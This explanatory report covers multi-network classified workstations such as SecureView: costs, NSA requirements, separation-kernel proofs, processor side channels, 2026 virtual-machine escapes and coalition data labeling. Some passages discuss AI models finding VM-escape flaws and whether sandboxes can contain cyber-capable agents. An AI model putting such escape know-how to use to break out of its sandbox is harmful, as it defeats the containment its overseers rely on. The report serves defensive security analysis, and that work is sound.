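SecureView can give each network its own card and cable, as the simpler NetTop did, or use tunnels to carry all the networks over a single card and cable. David DeProspero, SecureView's chief engineer, explains the second method in AFCEA's *A TITAN Set of Solutions*. Its requirements depend on whether the network the cable belongs to is more or less sensitive than the networks inside the tunnels.

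SecureView uses a single VPN to carry SIPRNet over JWICS. Everyone on JWICS has a clearance high enough for SIPRNet, so the tunnel mainly keeps the two networks from mixing. It needs relatively little extra hardware.

Carrying JWICS over SIPRNet or the internet is riskier, because people on the carrier network must not be able to read the traffic. Agencies have traditionally used special encryptors that the NSA certifies for classified information. The NSA's Commercial Solutions for Classified (CSfC) program lets them use commercial products instead if they follow the agency's published designs. SecureView does this with two VPNs, one inside the other:

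Top Secret guest → inner VPN → outer VPN → network driver machine → internet → outer VPN server → inner VPN server → JWICS

The inner VPN encrypts each packet, and the outer VPN encrypts the result. An eavesdropper on the internet has to break both layers, so a flaw in one should not expose the data unless the other has the same flaw. A Trojan horse in the guest also has to get through two VPN machines, whereas NetTop's laptop had one encryptor.

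Assured Information Security, the contractor that develops SecureView, added support for CSfC in 2014. A laptop or tablet can reach Unclassified and Secret networks, or Secret and Top Secret networks, over a single unclassified connection, including Wi-Fi. HAP offered the same adjacent pairs. Adam (2024) explains in *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions (CDS)* that an agency that wants this arrangement must both register the encryption with the NSA's CSfC office and get the workstation approved as a cross-domain product.

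Running every network over a single cable is most useful where new wiring is difficult. In AFCEA's *Secure View Presents What Is Needed*, DeProspero describes buildings that the government built for one mission and one network, but whose occupants later needed several networks. However, if the cable breaks, the analyst loses access to every network at once.

### Classified work from home

The COVID-19 pandemic greatly increased demand for these tunnels. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Advanced Battle Management System (ABMS) DeviceOne SecureView* describes a version for staff who suddenly had to work from home. It combines a SecureView device with CSfC encryption and servers in a SIPRNet data center. Those servers provide the user's desktop, applications and storage, according to a 2022 fact sheet from the laboratory.

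DeProspero says that remote access to classified networks became SecureView's most popular use, although the original request stressed high-performance applications at the desk. A teleworker's device is in effect a thin client, so it depends on the network and exposes little data if stolen. Self-encrypting drives protect whatever data remains on it.

Encryption does not stop someone in the room from reading the screen. The laboratory tried replacing the monitor with a virtual reality headset, which made DeProspero nauseous, and then switched to augmented reality goggles that let the wearer see the room. Security officials told the laboratory that removing the monitor was only a first step toward allowing very sensitive networks outside the secure rooms built for them.

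### Prices and claimed savings

According to the laboratory's 2013 briefing, a suitable desktop computer cost $795 before options under an Air Force purchasing deal. A XenClient XT license had a list price of $610, but agencies could get one through the laboratory for $249, including the first year of software maintenance. Support cost as little as $25 a seat for large orders, and installation cost extra.

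The computer and license together came to $1,044. The table compares this with buying a $795 computer for each network.

| Networks per user | Separate computers | One SecureView | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $795 | $1,044 | 31% more |
| 2 | $1,590 | $1,044 | 34% less |
| 3 | $2,385 | $1,044 | 56% less |
| 4 | $3,180 | $1,044 | 67% less |
| 6 | $4,770 | $1,044 | 78% less |

The comparison somewhat favors SecureView, because a workstation with six complete guests would have needed 12 to 18 gigabytes of memory for the guests alone. But it also leaves out costs that are higher with separate computers, such as power, extra monitors and office space.

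Intel made a broader estimate, in a white paper that Connected Social Media posted in January 2013. It put the total cost of SecureView at up to 67 percent below that of separate computers and 45 percent below that of thin clients. For 10,000 users, it counted:

- desktop, server, network and other hardware over an entire upgrade cycle
- preparation, deployment and continuing management
- electric power
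- the time analysts lose when they wait for slow servers or busy networks.

Intel was a partner in the project, so it had a reason to favor the result. The saving over separate computers is plausible, since purchase prices alone give a 56 percent saving for three networks. The saving over thin clients is harder to accept because it includes analysts' waiting time, which depends on guesses about how long they wait and what their time is worth. An agency would not see that part of the saving in its budget.

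The two percentages can also be used to compare thin clients with separate computers, a comparison Intel did not advertise. If separate computers cost $100, thin clients cost $60 and SecureView costs $33. By Intel's estimate, an agency that had already replaced its separate computers with thin clients had saved $40 of the possible $67.

### Users and contracts

Wetsig (2022), in *AFRL-developed cross-domain access system expands across federal government*, reported that SecureView had more than 16,000 users in August 2022, twice as many as in 2017. The Air Force Research Laboratory had added 1,500 that year and planned to add another 4,000 by 2023. Some sites had more than 30 domains on one workstation. Some of those domains must share a classification level. A network shared with a particular group of allies, for example, counts as a separate domain even if it is Secret like SIPRNet. Thirty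 complete guests would need 60 to 90 gigabytes of memory at the 2013 rate of 2 to 3 gigabytes each, so such sites probably run many of them as thin sessions or keep only some open at a time.

After winning a new contract in January 2025, Assured Information Security posted the newest figures, more than 18,000 workstations at over 85 sites. The number of users may differ, since people on different shifts can share a machine. If the two numbers were roughly equal, SecureView had gained about 2,000 users since August 2022, half as many as the laboratory had planned to add by 2023.

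Washington Technology's *Assured Information Security wins $300M Air Force recompete* (2025) calls SecureView the government's current standard, set by the intelligence director's office, for access to networks at several security levels. The new contract, EVEREST, is worth up to $300 million over up to ten years. Under the previous contract, which began in 2019, the laboratory had committed about $99.6 million. Divided among 18,000 workstations, that is about $5,500 each, or roughly $1,000 each per year.

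This is far more than $25 a seat. Some of the money went into research, new features and installations, so $1,000 is not the price of maintaining one workstation. But the 2013 prices clearly covered only a small part of what the government must spend to keep such a product in use.

Spending has since increased. HigherGov's *FA875025DB001* lists three bids for the EVEREST contract and orders worth up to $165.2 million. More than half of that is in a single July 2025 order to deploy and sustain cross-domain access technology (HigherGov, *FA875025DB001-FA875025FB017*). The Space Force placed another order that month, worth up to $21.2 million (HigherGov, *FA875025DB001-FA875025FB016*).

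### Raise the Bar

The expense continues partly because the NSA keeps changing its requirements. Its Raise the Bar program sets rules for how companies and agencies design, test and use cross-domain products. Green Hills Software, a supplier to this market, dates the first version to 2018. The NSA updates the rules every year to account for new threats and newly found weaknesses, according to Adam, a Pentagon official. The rules apply to every cross-domain product the US government operates and to those that companies develop for foreign military sales.

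DeProspero says the laboratory has to release a new version of SecureView as new requirements come out. Changes to a product then go through laboratory testing. A full assessment covers every feature, even those the customer does not plan to use, while a smaller one covers only what has changed since the last test. Testers may also visit the sites where the product runs, and each site needs a new accreditation every year.

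In January 2022, a White House memorandum on the security of classified systems put pressure on agencies to comply with Raise the Bar. Federal News Network's *Defense, intel agencies look to “raise the bar” on cybersecurity* reported that the memorandum required defense and intelligence agencies to inventory their cross-domain products and report their progress toward compliance, along with any lack of funding that prevented it.

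The rules address a weakness in the older approvals, which could leave a product in use long after attackers had learned new methods. They also put products with few users at a disadvantage. Adam estimates that a new cross-domain product takes at least two to five years and millions of dollars to build. Testing one costs about the same whether it has 500 users or 18,000, so the cost per user is lower for a widely used product.

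This may be why Assured Information Security can describe SecureView as one of only two products the NSA has certified for this kind of access. The other is probably Everfox's Trusted Thin Client, which is also on the NSA's list. With so few products, the NSA can examine each more closely, but a serious flaw in either would affect thousands of desks.

### OpenXT and current development

SecureView no longer depends on a Citrix product. The code of XenClient XT became open source in June 2014 under the name OpenXT. According to Assured Information Security's *Open Source Projects*, SecureView is built on OpenXT, which the company now maintains. *Intel hosts OpenXT Summit on Xen Project based Client Virtualization* (Persaud, 2016) describes OpenXT as a toolkit that different companies can use to make their own products by combining open and proprietary parts. Persaud was working on OpenXT at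 the time as a consultant to BAE Systems.

The laboratory had promoted SecureView as a way to avoid dependence on one supplier. Open code makes it easier to change suppliers than a proprietary hypervisor would, because another contractor can read the code and take over the work. But the government has not yet done so. Assured Information Security has won both main contracts and also maintains the toolkit, so a competitor would start with much less experience.

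Developers are also trying to make OpenXT less dependent on Intel. An OpenXT proposal would replace the current measured-launch program with TrenchBoot, an open-source alternative that also works with AMD processors. In April 2025, programmers on a mailing list were still discussing the fourteenth version of the changes Linux would need for TrenchBoot.

Under EVEREST, Assured Information Security plans to support more kinds of hardware, link more closely to cloud services and develop workstations that can repair some of their own faults. The laboratory is also working on its first hardware-based cross-domain product. Adam points out that hardware can cost much less to maintain over the life of a weapon system, because cross-domain software needs regular patches for as long as it is in use.

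## How strong the separation is

NetTop, thin clients and SecureView use software to provide the separation that a physical gap between computers used to provide. How secure that separation is depends heavily on how much code the software contains. Separation kernels usually have fewer than 10,000 lines of code, and researchers have proved that some of them keep programs apart as designed. Commercial hypervisors and their host operating systems are far larger and have a worse record. Between July and November 2026, researchers disclosed at least four flaws that could let a program break out of a virtual machine on a Linux host.

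### Separation kernels and MILS

John Rushby introduced the separation kernel in 1981. A multilevel operating system has to enforce a whole security policy, with labels on every file and exceptions for trusted programs, and evaluators have to examine all of it together. Rushby wanted to split this job. *Verification of a Generative Separation Kernel* (Haque, D'Souza and colleagues, 2020) explains that he saw a system's security as coming partly from keeping its components apart and partly from what particular components do. The kernel provides only the first part. It should make the partitions on one processor behave like computers in different rooms, connected only by cables the designer chose to install.

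For the analyst who wants to copy a paragraph about shipping schedules into a Secret report, a designer could set up three partitions with two one-way channels:

Unclassified desktop → checking program → Secret desktop

The kernel only has to ensure that data moves along these two channels and nowhere else, so it needs no information about security levels. No channel leads out of the Secret desktop, so a Trojan horse there cannot send the report down, even if the checking program is full of bugs. A bad checking program could still let a malicious file up, so somebody has to evaluate it, but they can do so separately from the kernel and without studying either copy of Windows.

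Engineers call this way of building systems Multiple Independent Levels of Security, or MILS. Zhao, Sanán and colleagues (2017), in *High-Assurance Separation Kernels*, list four properties that the kernel has to provide:

- Data separation means that programs in one partition cannot change the programs or private data in another, or control its devices.
- Information flow security limits communication between partitions to authorized channels.
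- Temporal separation means that partitions take turns with a shared resource, and that the kernel cleans it between turns.
- Damage limitation keeps a failure in one partition from spreading to the others.

The kernel cannot check whether a channel should exist. If a designer mistakenly connects the Secret desktop directly to the Unclassified one, Secret data can leak through that connection even if the kernel works perfectly.

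In 2007 the NSA published the Separation Kernel Protection Profile. A protection profile is a Common Criteria document that states what a type of product must do and what evidence its maker must supply. Green Hills Software's INTEGRITY-178B passed an evaluation against the NSA's profile in 2008 at EAL6+, well above the EAL4+ of the Linux systems in most cross-domain products. The profile lasted only until 2011, although according to Zhao and colleagues the NSA continued to recommend separation kernels for security-critical systems. Makers no longer had a US standard written for their product, and buyers who wanted strong evidence had more reason to look at mathematical proofs.

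### What the Muen proof covers

Muen is an open-source separation kernel of about 4,000 lines for Intel processors. Its users describe the partitions they want, the memory each one needs and the order in which they run. A generator of about 41,000 lines then builds a kernel and page tables for that one system. The page tables translate the addresses a guest uses into locations in physical memory, and they stop one guest from reaching another's memory.

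Haque and colleagues set out to verify Muen after its developers had already built it, which is harder than designing a kernel and its proof together. They compared the real system with an ideal one in which every guest has a private memory of its own. The proof depends on an equation that has to hold for every guest and every address *a* that the guest uses:

physical memory at table(guest, *a*) = the guest's private memory at *a* in the ideal system

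They showed that the equation holds when the system starts and that every operation, such as a write to memory or a tick of the timer, leaves it true, so it holds at every later moment.

Suppose the Secret guest writes to its address 100, which its page table maps to physical address 5,000. If the Unclassified guest's address 40 also mapped to 5,000, the write would change what the Unclassified guest reads there. In the ideal system, the write would not affect what that guest reads, so the equation would fail for the Unclassified guest. The proof therefore requires that addresses in different guests never map to the same physical address, unless the designer has declared a channel there or neither guest can write to it.

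The generator has to meet this condition, but it was too large and untidy to verify, so the researchers wrote a separate program that checks its output for each new system. Checking every address would have taken days, because a guest's address space is about 256 terabytes. The program checks only the memory in use, which took 5.6 seconds on average. Twelve configurations passed, including some that imitated a multilevel system. In three others, from a later version of Muen, the program found undeclared shared memory. Muen's developers were interested in adding the checker to their tools.

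The researchers found no major faults in the kernel. The work took three to four person-years and produced about 20,000 lines of code and annotations, five times the length of Muen. The Verisoft XT project tried to do the same for Microsoft's Hyper-V, a larger, commercial hypervisor, but did not finish.

The proof assumes that Intel's page tables and virtualization features behave as the researchers modeled them, and that the clocks on all the processors agree when scheduling begins. In the model, the system halts if a guest attempts an illegal operation, such as using an invalid address, so the proof does not cover a machine that keeps running afterwards, as a workstation serving several networks would probably have to. The clock assumption is easy to test on a real machine, but the processor assumption is much harder to test because manufacturers do not publish their full designs.

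### Aircraft and desktops

Separation kernels first came into use in aircraft. In the 1990s, aircraft makers began running several programs on one computer instead of giving each its own, and they had to be sure that a fault in one program would not disturb another. These kernels suit aircraft well because the designers know every program in advance, so they can set the schedule and divide the memory before the computer starts. Safety rules also require rigorous evidence, so the makers had to pay for careful development anyway.

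Separation kernels are a poor match for desktop computers. They leave out device drivers and file systems to stay small, so these have to be supplied in separate partitions and kept working on each new PC. Windows and Linux also rearrange their memory constantly, while the simplest separation kernels give each partition a fixed block. *Secure System Virtualization* (Nemati, 2017) treats this as a central problem, because ordinary operating systems cannot run on a separation kernel that does not let them manage memory as they run. Giving them more freedom to do this increases how much has to be proved about the kernel.

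These obstacles had shrunk by 2017. Several of the 20 kernels that Zhao and colleagues compare can run Linux in a partition, and separation kernels were usually sold in this form by then. The small market was probably a bigger problem. Central Command's One Box One Wire project had planned to put a separation kernel on analysts' desks, but the buyers for such a workstation were the same few agencies that had bought NetTop. SecureView runs on Xen instead of a very small separation kernel, but it follows part of the MILS design by running network drivers and encryption in separate virtual machines.

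### Leaks through shared processors

Even a kernel with no mistakes shares a processor between its partitions. Processors keep recently used data in a cache, a small memory that is much faster than the main one. If a program in the Secret partition fills part of the cache, a program in the Unclassified partition may find that its own data takes longer to read, and can infer something about what the Secret program did. This can happen even when the page tables are all correct and no data moves along a forbidden channel.

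Nemati demonstrated an attack of this kind that broke the isolation between partitions. It also invalidated earlier proofs, whose mathematics was sound but which assumed a processor without caches, unlike the ones people were using. Nemati proposed several countermeasures and a way to repair the proofs by including the cache in the statement of what the kernel must protect.

The problem became widely known in January 2018, when researchers disclosed Meltdown and Spectre, two families of flaws in most modern processors. To save time, a processor predicts which instructions will come next and starts on them early. If the prediction is wrong, it discards the results, but traces remain in the cache, and a hostile program can sometimes work out secret data from them. That August, researchers disclosed Foreshadow, which Intel called L1 Terminal Fault. On affected Intel processors, a program in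 one virtual machine could read data that the hypervisor or another virtual machine had left in a cache they shared.

Temporal separation failed because the processor was not properly cleared between guests. Hypervisors began to clear the cache before handing the processor to a guest. That was not enough where a single core could run two guests at once, so operators also had to schedule guests more carefully or turn off that ability, which slowed their systems. Intel fixed the flaw in later processors.

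Such problems have continued. Lisko's *Patching at Fleet Scale, Twice* reports that in August 2026 the cloud company DigitalOcean had to deal with a weakness in AMD processors' protections against these attacks. The Hacker News' *Google Cloud Warns Three AMD Turin CPU Flaws Could Leak Data* (2026) reported three more in November. Google told customers to update the operating systems in their virtual machines, then stop and start the machines.

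Those three flaws could expose one program's data to another program inside the same virtual machine. If each virtual machine holds one security level, as in NetTop or SecureView, the leak stays within that level, although it could still violate need-to-know restrictions. On a multilevel operating system, the two programs could be working at Top Secret and Secret, so the leak could cross levels. Giving each level its own virtual machine therefore protects against some processor flaws that would be serious on a multilevel system.

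### Escapes from virtual machines

Most escapes involve ordinary programming mistakes. On March 4, 2025, Broadcom released fixes for three flaws in its VMware software that attackers were already using. The first let someone with administrator rights in a virtual machine run code in the host process that operated it. The second let an attacker in that process reach the core of the hypervisor, and the third leaked the process's memory. The flaws defeated data separation first, then damage limitation. Broadcom offered no workaround, so customers had to install new versions.

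The first flaw affected VMware's desktop product as well as its server product. NetTop relied on SELinux to contain such an attack, but the second VMware flaw shows that this kind of inner barrier can also have flaws.

In 2026, researchers began to find flaws like these with AI. The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) describes one that Paulos Yibelo of the security firm pwn.ai found in October by directing OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which did most of the reasoning. Yibelo showed on the live service of the cloud company Vercel that a program in a virtual machine could read the host's memory. On pwn.ai's test machines, Yibelo could also crash the host or take control of it. AlmaLinux's *PwnEscape (CVE-2026-99999)* (2026) reported that Red Hat and the Linux kernel's security team rated the flaw critical.

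PwnEscape was a flaw in the host's Linux kernel, in the network code that handles packets from guests, rather than in the boundary around the virtual machine. The fix makes the kernel check certain packet data before acting on it, and the programmer who wrote it called it only an additional layer of defense. SecureView handles packets in a separate network driver machine, so a similar mistake there should give an attacker control of that machine but not the whole workstation. This is good evidence for breaking up the host, even when the hypervisor stays the same.

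*VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (Dinaburg, 2026) reports that an OpenAI model found previously unknown flaws in common virtualization software within hours and with little human help. Older tests are therefore less reassuring than they were. In 2001, the NSA's evaluators had found no way out of NetTop after weeks of work, but an attacker can now run a search of that size and repeat it after every update. Defenders can run the same search first, but this helps only if they can also install the fixes quickly.

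### A flaw in the page tables

The case most relevant to the Muen proof came in November 2026. According to The Hacker News' *Linux KVM Flaw CVE-2026-99312 Lets Guest VMs Access Host Memory* (2026), Oren Yomtov of Terra Security found a flaw in KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux. Researchers could read about 127 gigabytes of the server's memory from a virtual machine on DigitalOcean. On a shared server, that memory can include other customers' data. The researchers could also change the host's memory on a server of their own.

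Like Muen, KVM uses page tables to confine its guests. In one unusual situation, KVM left the processor using a page table in memory that the kernel had already freed for reuse. The guest could then gain control of that table and use it to reach any physical address, so data separation failed completely. The fix makes KVM reset its memory settings in that situation.

Muen's generator lays out every page table before the machine starts, so a table should never end up in memory that the kernel has reused. KVM constantly creates and discards tables because cloud customers start and stop virtual machines, and some run virtual machines inside others. Programmers introduced the KVM mistake in 2022 while fixing a different security flaw, and it stayed in Linux for almost four years. After a similar change to Muen, somebody would have to redo the affected part of the proof and would have a good chance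 of noticing the mistake.

That feature, running one virtual machine inside another, also caused two of the other escapes in 2026. One was Januscape, which DigitalOcean had to patch in July. The Hacker News (2026) reported in August that the other, Zapscape, could give a guest full control of the host. Many cloud companies avoided the November flaw because they had never turned the feature on for AMD processors. An analyst's workstation can usually do without it too, so three of the year's four escapes are weak evidence about a workstation with a minimal configuration.

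SecureView also runs Xen, which has different code from KVM. A count of published flaws would not show which is safer, since researchers look hardest at the software that large clouds use. *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026), a comparison of five products that isolate programs for AI systems, examines six kinds of evidence, including the history of known flaws and the speed of patches, and concludes that none is enough on its own to judge a product. It found clear design differences between types of isolation but not between products of the same type.

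Cloud providers may fix flaws faster than defense agencies. The KVM maintainers learned of the November flaw on October 21, merged a fix 12 days later and released corrected kernels on November 17. DigitalOcean updated its servers while they were running. It had done the same for Januscape on most servers, but several hundred with older kernels needed more work, such as moving customers elsewhere or writing a special patch. Fixes to SecureView have to wait for laboratory testing. Testing catches mistakes, possibly including ones like the faulty fix of 2022, but a known flaw can remain unfixed in the meantime.

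### Are separate computers safer?

Karger's argument that a virtual machine always adds code that can fail has held up well. None of the escapes described above could move a Secret file between two unconnected computers. But agencies also lose secrets in other ways, most of which a second computer doesn't prevent.

| Possible route between levels | Separate computers | Virtual machines on one computer |
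|---|---|---|
| Hypervisor and host system | No | Yes |
| Processor, cache and memory | No | Yes |
| Firmware | No | Yes |
| Keyboard, screen and other devices | Only if the computers share them | Yes |
| Common suppliers | Yes | Yes |
| Administrators who work on several networks | Yes | Yes |
| Disks and thumb drives | Yes | Yes |
| Guards and other transfer systems | Yes | Yes |

The fourth row is easy to overlook. Few people want several keyboards on their desk, so offices often install a switch that connects one keyboard and screen to several computers. Somebody then has to evaluate this small shared device, like the keyboard switch in Australia's Starlight.

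An agency that buys all its PCs from one maker may have the same faulty firmware on its Secret and Unclassified networks, which a hostile supplier could use to get into both. Getting data out of the Secret network is harder, because the PC there still has no connection to the outside. The attacker has to wait for someone to carry a disk across, or get the data past a guard. On a workstation with virtual machines, one flaw in the hypervisor can let the attacker both get in and get data out, since the Unclassified machine runs on the same hardware and may have an internet connection.

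Separate computers protect secrets better than they protect the machines themselves, because malicious software has to send data back across the gap to steal it but only has to cross once to destroy it. The thumb-drive worm infected Central Command even though its networks were physically separate.

People with legitimate access are even harder to stop. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst, copied hundreds of thousands of documents from SIPRNet onto discs and gave them to WikiLeaks. In 2013 Edward Snowden, who had worked as a system administrator for an NSA contractor, gave journalists a large collection of the agency's files. SIPRNet was already a separate network, and isolating it further would not have stopped someone who could carry a disc out of the building. Adding networks may even increase the risk, because each one needs administrators who have some way to bring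 in updates.

Separate networks can also have serious flaws inside them. In June 2026 a US official said that Anthropic's Mythos model had found vulnerabilities in classified government systems during an authorized test (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*). An insider, or malware on an infected disk, can exploit flaws like these whether the networks are separated physically or by virtual machines.

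How much the hypervisor matters depends on how large the other risks are. Some invented numbers make this clearer. Suppose an agency with separate computers has a 5 percent chance each year of a serious leak through people, disks or transfer systems. If it moves to virtual machines that add an independent 1 percent chance of an escape, the total becomes:

1 − (0.95 × 0.99) = 5.95 percent

If the agency spent some of its savings on better transfer systems and cut the first risk from 5 percent to 4, the total would fall to 4.96 percent, slightly below its original level. With a 10 percent chance of an escape, the total would be 14.5 percent, and no improvement elsewhere could bring it back to that level. Nobody outside the agencies knows which case is more realistic. The discoveries of 2026 suggest that an escape is more likely than it looked a few years ago, at least for any system that is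 slow to install fixes.

The danger is greatest when one of the networks is Unclassified, because people on that network open email and web pages from strangers every day. The officials who first approved NetTop did not allow it to connect to Unclassified networks.

An agency can follow that rule without going back to a separate computer for every network. An analyst with five classified networks and one Unclassified network could use a SecureView workstation for the classified networks and an ordinary PC for the Unclassified one. At the Air Force Research Laboratory's 2013 prices, the two machines would have cost $1,839, compared with $1,044 for a single workstation and $4,770 for six separate computers. For the extra $795, the agency would no longer have relied on the hypervisor to separate the classified networks from the Unclassified one, the boundary where an escape would do the most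 harm.

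## Partner networks and the return to labeled data

Many of the classified networks that end up on one desk hold information at the same level. The United States shares Secret information with many allies, but not the same information with all of them, so its regional commands have built separate Secret networks for different groups of partners. Central Command, the first major site for NetTop, was managing 12 of them in 2022. The DoD now wants allies to share networks on which software encrypts each file and labels it with the countries that may read it. The labels bring back part of multilevel security, but a hostile program on a cleared user's computer can still leak whatever that user opens. Forces from six countries used such a network in an exercise in spring 2026, but most of the consolidation was still at the planning stage.

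### Why coalitions multiply networks

The DoD built its main networks for its own people. SIPRNet is system-high and holds some Secret material that foreigners may not see, so allied officers need a separate network that holds only what the United States has agreed to show them.

The same problem arises between allies. A network that Japan and Australia share can hold only files that both may read. If a third country joins, the command has to build another network or remove whatever that country may not see. Five partners can form 31 groups, counting single countries, and 20 partners can form more than a million. Commands build networks only for the groups they work with most.

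Indo-Pacific Command ended up with about 20 networks this way, according to Defense One's *INDOPACOM is replacing a pile of partner-nation networks with just one* (2024). Brigadier General Mark Miles, who led work on a replacement, said that when Australia joins an exercise with Japan at the last minute, staff have to carry data between the two countries' networks on thumb drives or CDs, or watch two monitors.

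New technology doesn't remove these boundaries if the countries have not agreed on what to share. The US Army's I Corps tested a network that let an Australian email a Japanese officer. Because the three countries had no data-sharing policy, the network delivered the text but deleted any attachment. A speaker quoted in GovCIO Media's *Indo-Pacific Leaders Say Coalition Comms ‘Not a Technical Problem’* said more generally that networks "can only mirror" the agreements between partners.

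### Counts and costs

The figure of 12 for Central Command comes from *Collaborative Partner Environment (CPE)* (Kortabani, 2022), a briefing by an officer at the command. AFCEA's *A New Vision for Mission Partner Networking* quotes Lieutenant Colonel David Courter, an official of the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs the department's main networks. In June 2026 he complained of 11 SIPR networks on the Hawaiian island of Oahu and five versions of CENTRIXS, an older family of coalition networks. Sharing rules probably don't explain most of the 11 SIPR networks, since SIPRNet is a US network.

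Contractors give larger totals. A promotional article for the contractor HII in Air & Space Forces Magazine counts more than 80 separate sharing systems across all the commands. A sponsored post in Breaking Defense puts the number of accounts on Indo-Pacific Command's old systems at more than 28,000.

Published figures cover only part of the cost. The U.S. Air Force's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019) shows $10.1 million for research on CENTRIXS in fiscal 2019 and a request for $8.6 million in 2020. Slides from DISA propose regional data centers for partner networks, costing $24.4 million over fiscal 2016 to 2018. For fiscal 2027, House appropriators added $39.2 million for research on expanding partner networks, according to Federal Budget IQ, a site that tracks such spending. None of these sums includes the staff and equipment that keep existing networks running, which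 probably cost much more. The DoD CIO's *DoD’s Mission Partner Environment*, an official case for consolidation, describes the older practice as "a high risk, high cost approach" but gives no cost figure.

### A label, a policy check and a key

Data-centric security protects each file instead of relying on the network around it. Suppose the analyst has finished the Secret report on the port and wants Australian and Japanese officers to read it. In a common design, this takes six steps:

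1. The analyst marks the report as Secret and releasable to Australia and Japan. Labeling software stores the label in a form that other programs can read.
2. Encryption software creates a random key and encrypts the report with it. It then locks the key so that only a key service can unlock it, and stores the locked key with the report.
3. The software binds the label to the report by computing a keyed hash, a short number that depends on both the label and the key. Someone who adds a country to the label without knowing the key cannot compute the matching number.
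4. An Australian officer opens the file. The officer's computer sends the label, the hash and the locked key to the key service, with proof of the officer's identity.
5. A policy service looks up the officer's attributes, such as clearance and nationality, and compares them with the label.
6. If the officer passes, the key service unlocks the key, checks the hash and sends the key to the officer's computer, which decrypts the report.

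The policy service applies a rule such as this:

release the key only if (clearance ≥ file's level) and (country is on the release list) and (device is approved)

A Philippine officer with a Secret clearance fails the second test, and an Australian using an unknown laptop fails the third. Engineers call this approach zero trust because the system checks the user and device at every request instead of trusting everyone inside the network. Central Command's version combined the Trusted Data Format, a file format from the intelligence agencies, with commercial products for labeling, encryption, access rules and identity.

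Partners can then keep their files on one server. The analyst maintains a single copy of the report, and every reader sees a correction at once. Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, DISA's director, told the AFCEA conference that nobody knows in advance who will be in the next wartime coalition, and that its membership will change. With labeled files, a command can admit or remove a country by changing rules and attributes, although it cannot take back anything a departing member has already decrypted and saved.

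### Which half of multilevel security returns

The policy check restores much of the ban on reading up, because users cannot get keys to files above their clearance. The check also limits access by country, as compartments do in the older model. It restores the convenience of one shared store, which separate networks lack.

The six steps don't enforce the ban on writing down. Once the officer's computer has decrypted the report, a Trojan horse there can copy the text into a new file, label it Unclassified and send it anywhere the computer can reach. The binding doesn't prevent this, because the new file has its own key and valid hash. A multilevel operating system would block the copy, but ordinary Windows does not. A network with no path to a lower level also stops the leak, so labeled files are much safer inside a closed network than on one that reaches the internet.

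The design also adds components that everyone must trust. An attacker who controls the key service can unlock any encrypted file they can obtain. A flaw in the policy service, or a false entry in the list of users' attributes, can release keys to the wrong people.

Even if the software works perfectly, people choose many of the labels. If an analyst combines a paragraph releasable to Australia and Japan with one releasable to Australia and the Philippines, only Australia may read the result, and somebody has to notice this. Users who are unsure tend to choose labels that are too restrictive. In an article from DISA, an official named Voneida said that Indo-Pacific Command had asked staff to stop marking material "Secret//NOFORN," which bars all foreigners, because the habit was damaging their ability to share with allies.

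### From 12 networks to one

In March 2020 the DoD made it easier to join the partner networks by declaring in a memorandum that all networks for releasable Secret information belong to the same security domain. According to Kortabani's briefing, commands could then connect them without a cross-domain solution if they used alternative security measures, which a second memorandum listed that October. The countries' sharing rules had not changed, but labels and access checks could now enforce them in place of an approved device between the networks.

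Central Command planned to use this freedom in its Collaborative Partner Environment. Users would first pass labeled files between the existing networks. Later they would get one account instead of several. Staff would also label the old files in bulk and move them to a shared store. Network equipment and applications would follow. The link to SIPRNet would still need a cross-domain solution.

Three years later the command was still developing the system. The DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of a Line of Effort in the DoD’s Implementation* (2025) found that the department still shared classified information through multiple bilateral networks. The department had chosen an Air Force project called SABRE as its common solution, but the project had no clear standard for when it would be ready to release. The department also had no standard for labeling files on partner networks, and its data-centric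 plans did not comply with existing policy on sharing with foreigners. Officials did not approve a method for assessing the risks of such networks until March 2025. They agreed to write the labeling standard.

Indo-Pacific Command made more progress. Its Mission Network supported exercises in 2024, and the command aimed to connect 23 nations by the end of 2025. During the Balikatan exercise in April and May 2026, the network linked forces from six countries. Admiral Samuel Paparo, the commander, said this was the first time it had served as the force's primary command network, according to Naval News' *New INDOPACOM Mission Network links allies during Balikatan* (2026). The number of countries linked during Balikatan doesn't show whether the command reached its goal of 23, because an exercise need not include every connected country.

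Older equipment still supported the Balikatan 2026 exercise. U.S. Indo-Pacific Command's *Balikatan 2026 Debuts Groundbreaking Common Operating Picture* (2026) describes a map of forces that eight nations could see. Staff, including officers who decide what foreigners may see, had to make sure the data carried the right tags to pass through the networks and cross-domain solutions that fed the map.

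DISA has since taken over the Mission Partner Environment, the department's overall program for sharing with allies. According to a contract notice on FedOps, the full scope of the work during the handover did not become clear until February 2026. Smith (2026) reported in *DISA to Develop Coalition Data-Sharing Capability Under New MPE Strategy* that the agency's main project is the Coalition Information Environment, which is meant to connect existing systems rather than add another network for each operation. Stanton (2026) told a Senate subcommittee in *Statement for the Record* that the first live version was on track for January 2027.

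Two supporting projects are also unfinished. Access checks need reliable information about users, but in November DISA was still looking for a company to build a prototype identity service (Mitchell, 2026, *DISA shops for modernized identity prototype to support shift to zero-trust security*). A plan reported in *DISA issues additional notice to industry for massive migration of combatant commands* (Harper, 2026) would move the commands' common NIPRNet and SIPRNet services to a standard system, DoDNet, by the end of fiscal 2028. That should remove duplicates within each level, such as those on Oahu, without merging the levels.

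| Project | Aim | Latest status |
|---|---|---|
| Indo-Pacific Command Mission Network | Connect 23 nations | In use, and the primary command network in a spring 2026 exercise |
| Collaborative Partner Environment | Replace Central Command's separate partner networks | In development in July 2025 |
| SABRE | Connect commands and partners across the department | In development in July 2025 |
| Coalition Information Environment | Connect existing partner systems, starting in the Pacific | First live version due January 2027 |
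| Identity service | Supply users' attributes for access checks | DISA seeking a prototype in November 2026 |
| DoDNet for the commands | Standardize common services at each level | Due by the end of fiscal 2028 |

Smaller trials continue. Williams (2026) reported in *At last, Army seeing progress in Pacific network* that recent exercises had brought the Army and its partners closer to seeing their data on a single screen.

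### Multilevel security for AI in the field

The Air Force wants to go further and let AI systems work with several classification levels at once. Collins (2026), in *How the Air Force Is Making AI Safe for the Battlefield*, reported in July that the service's AI strategy prioritizes automated multilevel security, partly to support AI at the tactical edge, where units are close to the fighting. The article describes this priority and an upcoming conference panel but no fielded system.

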